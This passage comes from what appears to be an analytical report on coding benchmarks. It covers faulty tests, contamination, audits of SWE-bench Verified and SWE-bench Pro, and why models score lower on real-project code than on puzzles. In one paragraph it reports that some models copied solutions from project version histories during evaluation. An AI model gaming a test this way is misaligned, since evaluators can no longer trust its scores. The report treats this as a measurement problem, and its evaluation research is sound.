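    assert loan.days_overdue(date(2026, 3, 12)) == 6
```

Ten days have passed, one of them a Sunday, so the borrower owes for 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. The old code returns 7, so the test fails before the change and passes after it. It accepts both correct versions, but it also accepts this one:

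```python
def days_overdue(self, today):
    elapsed = (today - self.due_date).days
    return max(0, elapsed - elapsed // 7 - settings.GRACE_DAYS)
```

This code subtracts one day for each full week. If a loan is due on Saturday 7 March and comes back on Monday 16 March, two Sundays have passed but only one full week, so the borrower pays for five days instead of four. The test is too weak to detect this error, but it runs every line of the method, so a coverage rule like the one in MRG-Bench would not have removed it.

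### How pull requests became SWE-bench

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from past changes to 12 popular Python projects.

| Step | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All collected pull requests | 93,139 |
| Accepted, linked to an issue, and with changes to test files | 11,407 |
| Run successfully, with a test that fails before the change and passes after it | 2,294 |

About one in 41 of the pull requests considered for SWE-bench became a task, compared with one in 920 for SWE-rebench V2. The SWE-bench projects were well maintained, and the team worked out by hand how to install each release. But the benchmark's tasks are less varied, since 850 of the 2,294 come from a single project, the web framework Django.

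In SWE-bench, the model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, but never sees the tests. In 60% of tasks, only one test checks the new behaviour. The median task has 51 other tests that check whether existing features still work, so the benchmark often tests existing features more thoroughly than the fix.

The team anticipated the problem with `count_open_days`. They removed tasks whose tests failed before the fix because a name did not exist yet, since a model can't be expected to guess a name that the issue doesn't give. But a test can be too narrow in other ways. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue reporting that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its `copy` option. The test requires a warning with exact wording, including version numbers. The maintainers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model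 can't see.

### Why OpenAI made a verified subset

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the 2,294. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any one of them raised a serious objection. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague requests and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. In all, the review removed 68.3%, and OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks from the rest.

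GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the verified one. Some of the gain came from easier tasks. The reviewers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of the verified tasks. But scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, which supports OpenAI's view that the original benchmark contained many tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve.

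### What later audits found

Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own subset. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that does not appear in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks of this kind, but this one passed both their filter and a later human review.

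Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking behaviour the request leaves out. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. It is at least 16%, because the audit found 82 faulty tasks out of the benchmark's 500.

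Narrow and wide tests make models look worse than they are, while weak tests make them look better. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of wrong solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. One found a share of 12.75% for a single agent, and the other found an average of 7.8% across three systems on SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found 169 wrong solutions that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct.

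The highest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). For each fix, a language model wrote tests for nearby code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote flawed versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each version was wrong. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions from the 30 leading agents, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

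Some of these rejections are debatable. One Django task is to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The official fix converts the password to text first, but 25 submitted solutions don't, and the new test rejects them by using a numeric password. Handling numeric passwords may be a sensible precaution, but the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention them, so the stronger test could be too wide. Strengthening tests without making them wider requires judging what the request implies.

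### Puzzles have faulty tests too

Puzzles are easier to specify, but their tests can be just as weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to HumanEval. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each problem, and a program then varied them, for example by removing an item from a list or adding 1 to a number. This raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than 10 to 764.

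GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its accepted answers was wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. In one problem, the function must return the items two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then turned the result into a set, which doesn't keep its items in order. HumanEval's few simple inputs had not exposed the mistake.

Eighteen of the 164 reference solutions were faulty too. One is supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejects the 31st of every month because a pair of brackets is missing. HumanEval's original tests had not caught this error.

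The descriptions also had flaws. Liu and colleagues had to add rules to 83 problems to specify which inputs are allowed, such as positive numbers only. Siddiq and colleagues found spelling mistakes and unclear sentences in the prompts of nine benchmarks. Correcting them in HumanEval could improve results in Python but made no significant difference in Java.

These faults are much easier to fix in puzzles. Once someone has corrected the reference solution to `longest_run`, a program can generate a thousand strings and use the solution to compute the expected answers. A new test for a pull request needs a working project and has to allow for many different designs. This may be why UTBoost, which also had a language model write extra tests, strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (Yu, Cao and colleagues).

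### How solutions leak, and how to tell

Contamination affects both kinds of task, but the answers reach the training data in different ways. Popular puzzles have many published solutions, often on the same sites as the problems. The solution to a repository task is part of every later version of the project, and release notes and discussions may also describe it. A model can therefore have been trained on the answer even if its training data did not include the benchmark.

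Researchers can look for memorisation of puzzles by changing the question. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar and D'Ambros, 2022) tested Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a programming practice website. Codex solved 111 on the first attempt and the rest within a few more. The researchers then removed or altered parts of the problems.

| Problem given to Codex | Solved |
|---|---|
| Without the format of the input and output | 84 of 100 |
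| Only the first sentence, which did not state the goal | 33 of 88 |
| With a different goal | 3 of 20 |

The second row is the strongest evidence of memorisation. One prompt mentioned only that a Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names, yet Codex wrote a program to calculate the average mark, as the full problem required. The first row is weaker evidence, because Codex may have inferred the format from the site's usual conventions. In the third row, Codex often answered the original question, for example by returning the sum of a set of numbers when asked for the product. But models can also mistake an unfamiliar task for a familiar one without having memorised a particular solution, as with the nested brackets in HumanEval.

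Siddiq and colleagues instead used a tool that detects copied code to compare models' answers with HumanEval's reference solutions. They report evidence of contamination in GPT-3.5 Turbo and CodeGen-2.5. This method is less reliable for very short functions because programmers who follow the same conventions may independently write nearly identical code.

Changing the goal is harder for a repository task because the tests, and perhaps the project, would have to change with it. OpenAI instead checked whether models could recall the original fix. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three recalled details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's ID. These examples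 prove that the models had seen some solutions, but because they are selected examples, they do not measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

Contamination is especially hard to separate from ability when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` option that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django added this option around version 4.1. A model that remembered the later version could pass a test that a capable programmer who had never seen it would probably fail.

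Knowledge of a project can be legitimate expertise, however. A programmer who has used Django for years knows a lot about its design, and an employer would want a model to know it too. Remembering the solution to a puzzle like `longest_run` has little use beyond that puzzle. What a model remembers about a repository can help it work on next month's issue, but can also contaminate a test based on last year's.

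Solutions can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Testing what a model remembers would not detect this, so the evaluator has to examine what the agent did or remove any history from after the task's starting point before the test.

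### Fresh tasks, private code and new tasks

One defence against contamination is to keep replacing the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench so that anyone could add issues from after a model's training date, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench Live and SWE-MERA follow this plan. Comparing scores on older and newer tasks is also a test for contamination, because a model that relies on memory should do worse on the newer ones. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones, which is little sign of contamination. But new issues can be as vague as old ones, and frequent replacement leaves less time to check them. Scores from different months are also harder to compare because they come from different tasks.

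Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to restrict access to the code. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which the team keeps private
- 276 tasks from 18 private projects bought from start-ups

The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. These licences can't keep code out of a training set, but they may have helped. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

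The tasks are also larger. The average solution changes 107 lines in about four files, and Deng and colleagues excluded changes of only a few lines. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. To make the tests fair, people rewrote each request and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests use.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, but others soon objected. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem it found was weak tests. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but every test supplies one. Another test requires the wrong behaviour, because the original programmers had made a mistake and the benchmark copied the version of their test from before they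 fixed it.

Later in 2026, OpenAI published its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter passed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

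OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write tasks specifically for testing models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, with 100 new change requests for 87 real projects. Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched project. For nearly half the tasks, the grader must also correctly judge a set of control solutions, including alternative, lazy and adversarial ones. In the lending project, the version with the calculation inside `days_overdue` could serve as the alternative solution, and the version that subtracts one day per week as the lazy one. Together they would expose the narrow test and the weak one. Pigott keeps 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination.

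### What each repair takes away

Each of these repairs makes a task easier to check but less like the work it came from. In the style of SWE-bench Pro, the librarian's complaint about Sundays might become:

- Add a function `count_open_days(start, end)` to `lending/opening_hours.py`.
- Count the days after `start`, up to and including `end`, but leave out Sundays.
- Make `days_overdue` call this function and then subtract `settings.GRACE_DAYS`.

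The test that imports `count_open_days` is now fair, but the model no longer has to decide where the calculation belongs or discover that the library has a grace period. That part of the task is now a puzzle with a signature, a full description and a test, so the model could write `count_open_days` without opening the project.

When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and function names, GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But the requirements also explain what the software should do, so some failures may be real misunderstandings, and working out what a vague request means is part of a programmer's job. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

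Other repairs have similar drawbacks. OpenAI's review for SWE-bench Verified removed vague requests, which are common in real projects, and left a larger share of quick fixes. Deleting a project's whole history prevents copying, but programmers often consult that history to learn why the code is the way it is. Pigott's projects are real, but the requests were created only to test models.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tries to keep the requests short and natural by changing the grader instead. An AI agent follows instructions from experts and writes tests to fit each submitted solution, so the grader can accept a helper with any name. The request therefore doesn't have to tell the model how to design its answer, but two solutions to the same task may be graded with different tests, and the score depends partly on how well the grading agent understands the project.

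## How far scores on the two kinds of code differ, and why

The same model scores much lower on code from real projects than on self-contained problems. This difference appears repeatedly, even though faulty tests affect both kinds of benchmark. In most published comparisons, the model had one attempt and little or no access to the rest of the project.

### Whole classes from real projects

One of the widest score gaps is between RealClassEval, a benchmark of 400 Python classes from GitHub, and ClassEval, which has 100 hand-written classes. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models on both. Half of the GitHub classes come from CodeSearchNet, an older collection used to train many code models. The other half come from repositories created after 31 March 2025, too late for any of the seven models to have trained on them.

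Each model received a skeleton of the class, with signatures and docstrings but no method bodies, and had to write the whole class in one attempt. A skeleton of the lending project's `Loan` class would include `days_overdue` and its one-line description, but nothing about `count_open_days` or `GRACE_DAYS`. The program Pynguin generated the tests for the GitHub classes. The score is the average share of tests passed, which is more lenient than pass@1 because a class that passes nine tests out of ten still scores 0.9.

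The models passed 84 to 89% of the tests on the hand-written classes and 25 to 34% on the real ones. The average gap per class ranged from 44 to 61 points across models and was widest for GPT-5. All seven models scored within about nine points of each other on the real classes, even though GPT-5 came out almost a year after the much smaller Qwen 2.5 Coder. Using a stronger model seems to have helped little in this set-up, which suggests that the prompts left out something the models needed.

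Having seen the code before made almost no difference to the models' scores. Six of the seven models did slightly better on the newer classes than on the older ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS, at 9 points. Rahman and colleagues assume that the models had trained on the older classes but can't confirm it.

### Functions with and without dependencies

ClassEval and RealClassEval differ in their code, tests and requests, so comparing their scores doesn't show which difference causes the gap. CoderEval allows a narrower comparison because its standalone and non-standalone functions all come from real projects. The table gives the pass@1 scores that Yu and colleagues measured in 2023.

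| Model | Python, standalone | Python, non-standalone | Java, standalone | Java, non-standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 18.1% | 6.2% | 26.3% | 7.3% |
| PanGu-Coder | 19.5% | 8.9% | 43.9% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT | 35.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 19.7% |

These models are obsolete, but they were consistently two to four times as likely to solve a standalone function as a non-standalone one. The prompts contained only the function's name, signature and docstring, so to use one of the project's helpers, a model had to guess that it existed and what it was called.

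*Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. Of these functions, 50.8% depend on code in other files, 18.1% depend only on code in the same file, and 31.1% are standalone. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, solved about 27% of the benchmark in one attempt. Leading models at the time solved about 90% of HumanEval.

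The long, well-documented functions that REPOCOD takes from large projects are not typical of natural code. Their average cyclomatic complexity is 9.0, the same as that of the contest solutions in LiveCodeBench, and Liang and colleagues kept only functions with more than ten lines of docstring.

### Four possible explanations

The lower scores on natural code could have four causes:

- Missing context: the model can't see the project code that its answer has to work with.
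- Harder logic: the task takes more steps or more difficult reasoning, even with all the information available.
- Unclear requests: the description leaves out something that the tests check.
- Familiarity: models have had so much practice with puzzles that their puzzle scores are unusually high.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different consequences. An evaluator can supply missing context by giving the model access to the files, and can fix an unclear request by rewriting it. Failures caused by harder logic reflect a limit of the model itself. If familiarity explains the gap, the puzzle scores are the misleading ones.

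### Missing context

The most direct test keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the information given to the model. Liang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on REPOCOD. The table shows the share of functions GPT-4o solved.

| Code added to the signature and docstring | Standalone | Depends on the same file | Depends on other files | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
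| Functions that share words with the request | 39.3% | 31.1% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Functions with a similar meaning | 44.6% | 36.7% | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| The rest of the file | 39.3% | 35.0% | 16.3% | 26.8% |
| The functions that the original solution calls, and the code just above the gap | 35.1% | 31.1% | 12.2% | 22.8% |

Adding project code more than doubled the overall score. On functions that depend on other files, adding code found by a simple keyword search raised the score from 3.8% to 18.7%.

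The table also shows that context does more than supply missing definitions. Standalone functions need no definitions from the project, but GPT-4o still solved far more of them when it saw some of the project's code. It also did better when shown similar functions than when shown the functions that the original solution calls. Similar functions probably show how the project checks its inputs and arranges its results, which the tests can require.

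Context was of little use to GPT-4o unless it included more than half of a function's dependencies. The model solved 41.1% of the tasks when the keyword search found more than half of them, 16.4% when it found some but no more than half, and 20.3% when it found none. However, the group with the best coverage may also have contained easier tasks, because functions with few dependencies are easier to cover.

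The effect was even larger in a second experiment, which tested CodeRAG, a system that lets a model search a repository step by step while it works on an answer. Rahman and colleagues report that on DevEval, CodeRAG raised GPT-4o's pass@1 by 40.9 points and Gemini Pro's by 37.8 points compared with the same models without retrieved code.

The errors in RealClassEval fit the same explanation. The table shows how Python classified the failed tests.

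| Error | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributeError | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| AssertionError | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| NameError | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All others | 9.3% | 23.0% | 12.7% |

Python raises an AttributeError when code uses an attribute that an object doesn't have, such as `settings.grace_period` when the setting is called `GRACE_DAYS`. A TypeError often means the code passed the wrong kind or number of values, for example by calling `count_open_days` with one date instead of two. An AssertionError usually means the code ran but gave the wrong result. The models mostly computed something incorrectly on the hand-written classes, while on the real ones their code usually failed before a test could compare any results.

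A model without access to the rest of the project would make errors like these, but the same errors would appear if the tests relied on details of the original class that the skeleton doesn't mention. Rahman and colleagues read a sample of the tests and found that those in ClassEval mostly compare simple values, while those in RealClassEval often check type information and rely on outside packages. The error types therefore don't show whether the cause is missing context or unfair tests.

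RealClassEval also tested retrieval by giving each model the complete code of the two most similar classes from the older half of the benchmark. These classes came from other projects, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of missing project context. When some docstrings were missing, five of the seven models gained 4 to 7 points. With complete docstrings, no model gained significantly. GPT-5 didn't benefit in either case.

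An example from another project can show how programmers usually write a kind of class, but not what `settings` contains in this one. Such examples can also mislead the model. In three models whose errors changed noticeably, retrieval reduced total errors by 13%, but failed imports rose from 2 to 7, apparently because the models copied imports from the examples. The small gain from these examples therefore doesn't show that access to the right project would help only a little.

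### Harder logic

GPT-4o solved at most 45% of REPOCOD's standalone functions, about half the rate of leading models on HumanEval. Missing definitions can't explain this gap, but length and complexity probably explain some of it. GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% of functions longer than 232 tokens, which make up two fifths of the benchmark. On functions with a complexity of 11 or more, the best model solved 7%. Longer functions may also have more dependencies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of logic.

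Liang and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's failed answers and found two main causes. Many answers didn't check or convert their inputs properly, and others got the central procedure wrong or left part of it out. Better context might have prevented some of the input errors, since projects often have their own rules for handling unusual values.

CoderEval shows that natural functions do not always have harder logic than puzzles. In Java, ChatGPT solved 64.9% of the standalone project functions in one attempt but only 38.2% of HumanEval's problems. In Python, with ten attempts, it solved 47.6% of the standalone functions and 73.0% of HumanEval's problems. The comparison depends on which functions the researchers chose and how strictly they tested them.

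Rahman and colleagues also found that length and complexity explained only a small part of the gap between ClassEval and RealClassEval. But they measured both in the models' code, not in the original classes. A model that leaves out half the required behaviour produces short, simple code, so this method may underestimate how much harder the real classes were.

HumanEval Pro gives clearer evidence that harder logic can lower scores even when the task involves no repository. The model has to solve a problem and then use its solution to solve a more complex one. For example, it might write `longest_run` and then a function that uses it to find the string with the longest run in a list. Rahman and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 96.2% on HumanEval but 76.2% on HumanEval Pro.

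If o1-mini solved the original part as often as before, it must have succeeded at the added part about 0.762 / 0.962 = 79% of the time. The prompt contained all the necessary information, so missing project context can't explain the 20-point drop. But the extended problems were new, while solutions to HumanEval had been public for years, so some of the drop may come from the model's familiarity with the original problems.

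### Unclear requests

RealClassEval's documentation experiment seems at first to rule out unclear requests as a cause of the score gap. Complete docstrings raised the share of tests passed by at most about 3 percentage points compared with no docstrings, and nearly nine in ten results didn't change. Of 28 comparisons between complete docstrings and partial or missing ones, only two showed a statistically significant difference.

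This shows that the existing docstrings added little, but the requests may still have been unclear. A docstring like that of `days_overdue`, which leaves out the closed days and the grace period, would help a model very little. Scores on SWE-bench Pro dropped sharply when Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements, which suggests that such details can matter a great deal.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the problem more directly. In 25 of the 98 graded pieces of work in the SWE-Milestone benchmark, Ding found at least one test that depends on a name or file path that the description never gives and an agent couldn't infer.

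The project's build units (parts compiled together) failed in 80.6% of runs if they contained such a test, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one. To check that the hidden names could cause failures, Ding withheld one name at a time from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled, so even a correct solution would have failed.

Access to the project's files doesn't solve this problem, because the missing name belongs to code that doesn't exist yet. In four further benchmarks, Ding found that the problem affected at least a third of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries. It affected almost none when the creators had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Unclear requests can therefore explain much of a low score on some repository benchmarks but almost none of it on others.

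Removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone changed scores within individual repositories but left the agents' overall ranking much the same. A benchmark with this fault can still be useful for comparing models, even if its scores understate how much work a model can do.

### Familiarity with puzzles

The comparison of older and newer classes in RealClassEval shows that models gained little from having seen real code before, but it doesn't show whether practice with puzzles had raised their scores on puzzles. A better test of this explanation uses new, self-contained problems.

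*NaturalCodeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains 402 Python and Java problems collected from requests people sent to an online coding service, which is what "natural" in the title refers to. GPT-4 had the highest score, 52.8%, compared with 80.5% on HumanEval. Missing project code can't explain the low scores, because the problems don't come from repositories.

Most of the 39 models had a similar rank on both benchmarks, but some moved a long way.

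| Model | HumanEval | Rank | NaturalCodeBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2% | 10 | 24.8% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.0% | 11 | 38.9% | 9 |
| ChatGLM-4 | 72.6% | 12 | 43.9% | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 18 | 40.7% | 8 |
| Phi 2.7B | 53.7% | 23 | 4.2% | 33 |

The first three models were almost equal on HumanEval but up to 19 points apart on the users' problems. If the new problems were just harder, all three scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models had trained too narrowly on problems like HumanEval's, or had its solutions in their training data. Phi's fall fits the phi-1 results, where that model's advantage on HumanEval came entirely from problems that resembled its training exercises.

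Zhang and colleagues also suggest that weaker models are worse at following requests in users' own words. These requests average 78 words, compared with 23 for HumanEval, and often involve files or images. Both explanations imply that a HumanEval score is less informative for some models than for others.

For *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for code that developers had labelled as written by ChatGPT or Copilot, and adapted it into 376 problems. These problems reflect what programmers ask models to write, but they are not natural code in this report's sense because models wrote the original code.

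GPT-4.1 solved 74.5% of the Python problems. Two small models that did well on HumanEval lost much of their lead, with CodeGeeX4-9B falling from 82.3% to 54.0% and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 78.6% to 45.2%. The Python solutions average 35 lines, several times as long as HumanEval's, so longer tasks could account for some of the drop. Added difficulty alone doesn't readily explain the changes of rank in NaturalCodeBench, so they are better evidence of familiarity than these drops.

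### What coding agents changed

Scores from a single attempt without access to the project's files don't show how well today's coding agents perform. An agent can search for `GRACE_DAYS`, read `count_open_days`, run its code and fix what fails. AttributeErrors and TypeErrors, which caused about 70% of the failures in RealClassEval, are among the easiest for an agent to correct because Python reports the line and usually the name. However, an agent can't fix an error this way if the error appears only in a hidden test.

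The table lists earlier and current scores on repository tasks.

| Year | Benchmark | Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2, with files chosen by a search program | 2.0% |
| 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| 2025 | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | GPT-5 | 25.9% |
| 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | The leading agent in the SWE-ABS study | 78.8% |
| September 2026 | Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
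| November 2026 | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |

Only the two SWE-bench Verified scores are on the same tasks, and they show a rise of more than 45 points in about two years. Some of that rise may come from contamination or weak tests, but even on the stronger SWE-ABS tests, that agent scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o originally did. OpenAI found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which make it a poor measure of current models.

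ExpertCrowd-SWE is the best of these benchmarks for judging the current state of the field, because it is new and its creator checked the graders against known solutions. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, which was not significantly lower than Opus 5.5's score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%, and three other models scored between 32% and 34%. The tasks are much larger than those in earlier benchmarks. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

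These percentages include partial credit, so 67.3% doesn't mean Opus 5.5 completed two thirds of the tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. But Pigott selected the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of similar work.

Real-SWE tests agents on code that isn't on the public internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes, from private projects that the company licensed from other businesses. Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But on ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra was 17 points ahead of Fable 5.1.

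Two benchmarks of natural code can therefore rank the same models differently, just as a puzzle benchmark and a natural one can. Real-SWE has ten tasks, so a single task can move a score by up to ten points. The software around the model also differed. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments, the computing set-up alone could change an agent's score by more than the few points that often separate leading models.

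The rise in scores suggests that missing context was a major cause of the earlier gap, but agents gained access to files at the same time as the models inside them improved, so a comparison across years can't separate the two effects. REPOCOD and CodeRAG provide stronger evidence because in both, the same model did much better on the same tasks when it had more of the project's code.

The rise in scores also shows that harder logic did not permanently limit them. Agents now earn most of the available credit on some changes that are hundreds of lines long. But access to files doesn't make every task easy. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 across models and had little relation to their scores, so searching and trying for longer is not enough to do well.

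### Does a lower score mean that models cannot do real work?

Some readers draw a much broader conclusion from the gap. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Models solve nearly all the problems in the best-known puzzle benchmarks.
2. The same models solve far fewer tasks from real projects.
3. Programmers mostly work on real projects.
4. Therefore, models cannot do real programming work.

Liang and colleagues come close to this argument when they ask in their title whether language models can replace programmers and answer "Not Yet". Rahman and colleagues similarly treat pass rates on RealClassEval as a more accurate measure of what models can do with complex classes. Both gave reasonable warnings against relying on puzzle scores, but the broader conclusion doesn't follow.

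Inferring from a low score that a model lacks ability is the weakest step in the argument, because a score also depends on the information the model receives and on the tests. RealClassEval asked models to write a class without access to the project it belonged to, which programmers rarely have to do. A programmer given only the skeleton of `Loan` wouldn't know about the grace period either. In SWE-Milestone, some tests would have rejected a correct solution if it used a different name from the one in the tests.

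The second premise also depends on the date and the set-up. It was clearly true of GPT-4o on REPOCOD in 2024, when the model had one attempt and saw only a small selection of the project's code. Current agents still score lower on hard repository tasks than models do on HumanEval, but they complete many tasks that earlier models almost never did, so "cannot" is too strong.

A defender of the argument could answer that Real-SWE avoids most of these objections. Its agents could explore the whole project, its tasks came from working businesses, and the solutions weren't in public training data. The best agent still failed more often than it succeeded. If the tests are fair, this is good evidence that agents are unreliable on such work, although ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. But the same agent resolved real business tasks in more than a third of its attempts, which is evidence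 against the original conclusion.

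## Whether results on natural code predict practical usefulness better

When Wright switched from contest solutions to Java projects, he expected the results to say more about practical work. Program synthesis should ideally produce readable, human-like code, Wright argues, so a model's ability to represent code from real applications is the more valuable thing to evaluate. Written out in full, the argument is:

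1. Practical program synthesis aims at code that people can read and use in real projects.
2. Natural code is a sample of such code.
3. A result on a sample of the target carries over to the rest of the target better than a result on something else does.
4. Therefore, results on natural code transfer to practical use better than results on puzzles.

The conclusion can mean that natural code is closer in content to what programmers work on, that a model's score on natural code better predicts how useful the model will be, or that a higher score on it makes a noticeable difference to the model's users. Looking at the code is enough to check the first claim, but checking the other two requires a measure of usefulness from outside the benchmark.

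### Useful programs that belong to no project

The first premise leaves out many useful programs that are self-contained, such as a spreadsheet formula for an office worker, a one-off script for an analyst to rename 400 files, or a faster algorithm for a mathematician.

Suppose the librarian exports the lending project's loans to a spreadsheet, with due dates in column C and return dates in column D, and asks for the number of loans that are late and still out. The answer is one formula:

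```text
=COUNTIFS(C2:C500, "<" & TODAY(), D2:D500, "")
```

The librarian can describe the two columns in a sentence, so a model needs no other information. This request is much more like an MBPP problem than a GitHub issue.

Code models may also be increasing the amount of self-contained code that people want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The answers can differ because people take on different tasks when they have AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build a quick interactive data dashboard that they might never have started without it.

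### What public repositories leave out

The second premise is true of some project work, but benchmark creators prefer popular, well-tested projects in a few languages, so their samples of that work aren't random. For example, the public part of SWE-Bench Pro covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Many people use coding agents on a different kind of project. For *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) collected public pull requests from developers who use Anthropic's agent Claude Code. One group of these developers had opened 66% of their pull requests in repositories they owned. Someone working alone on a personal project can accept code that the maintainers of Django would send back.

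A benchmark can use natural code and still set an artificial task. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) object that repository benchmarks usually choose the missing code by a fixed rule, such as hiding one function, whether or not programmers want help at that point. They started from records of more than a billion interactions with code completion tools. Three researchers labelled 3,000 completions from a sample chosen to include many that programmers had rejected or heavily edited, and the team sorted the results into six categories. Language models then wrote 1,800 new tasks to fit those categories. DevBench's code is therefore synthetic, but its types of task come from real use. Wright's experiment, by contrast, took methods from real projects but had models rebuild them with their names removed, which no programmer needs a model to do.

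Tasks made from GitHub issues are more realistic. Epoch AI defends SWE-bench Verified by arguing that a model receives what a maintainer would see. But maintainers can also ask questions, and OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors.

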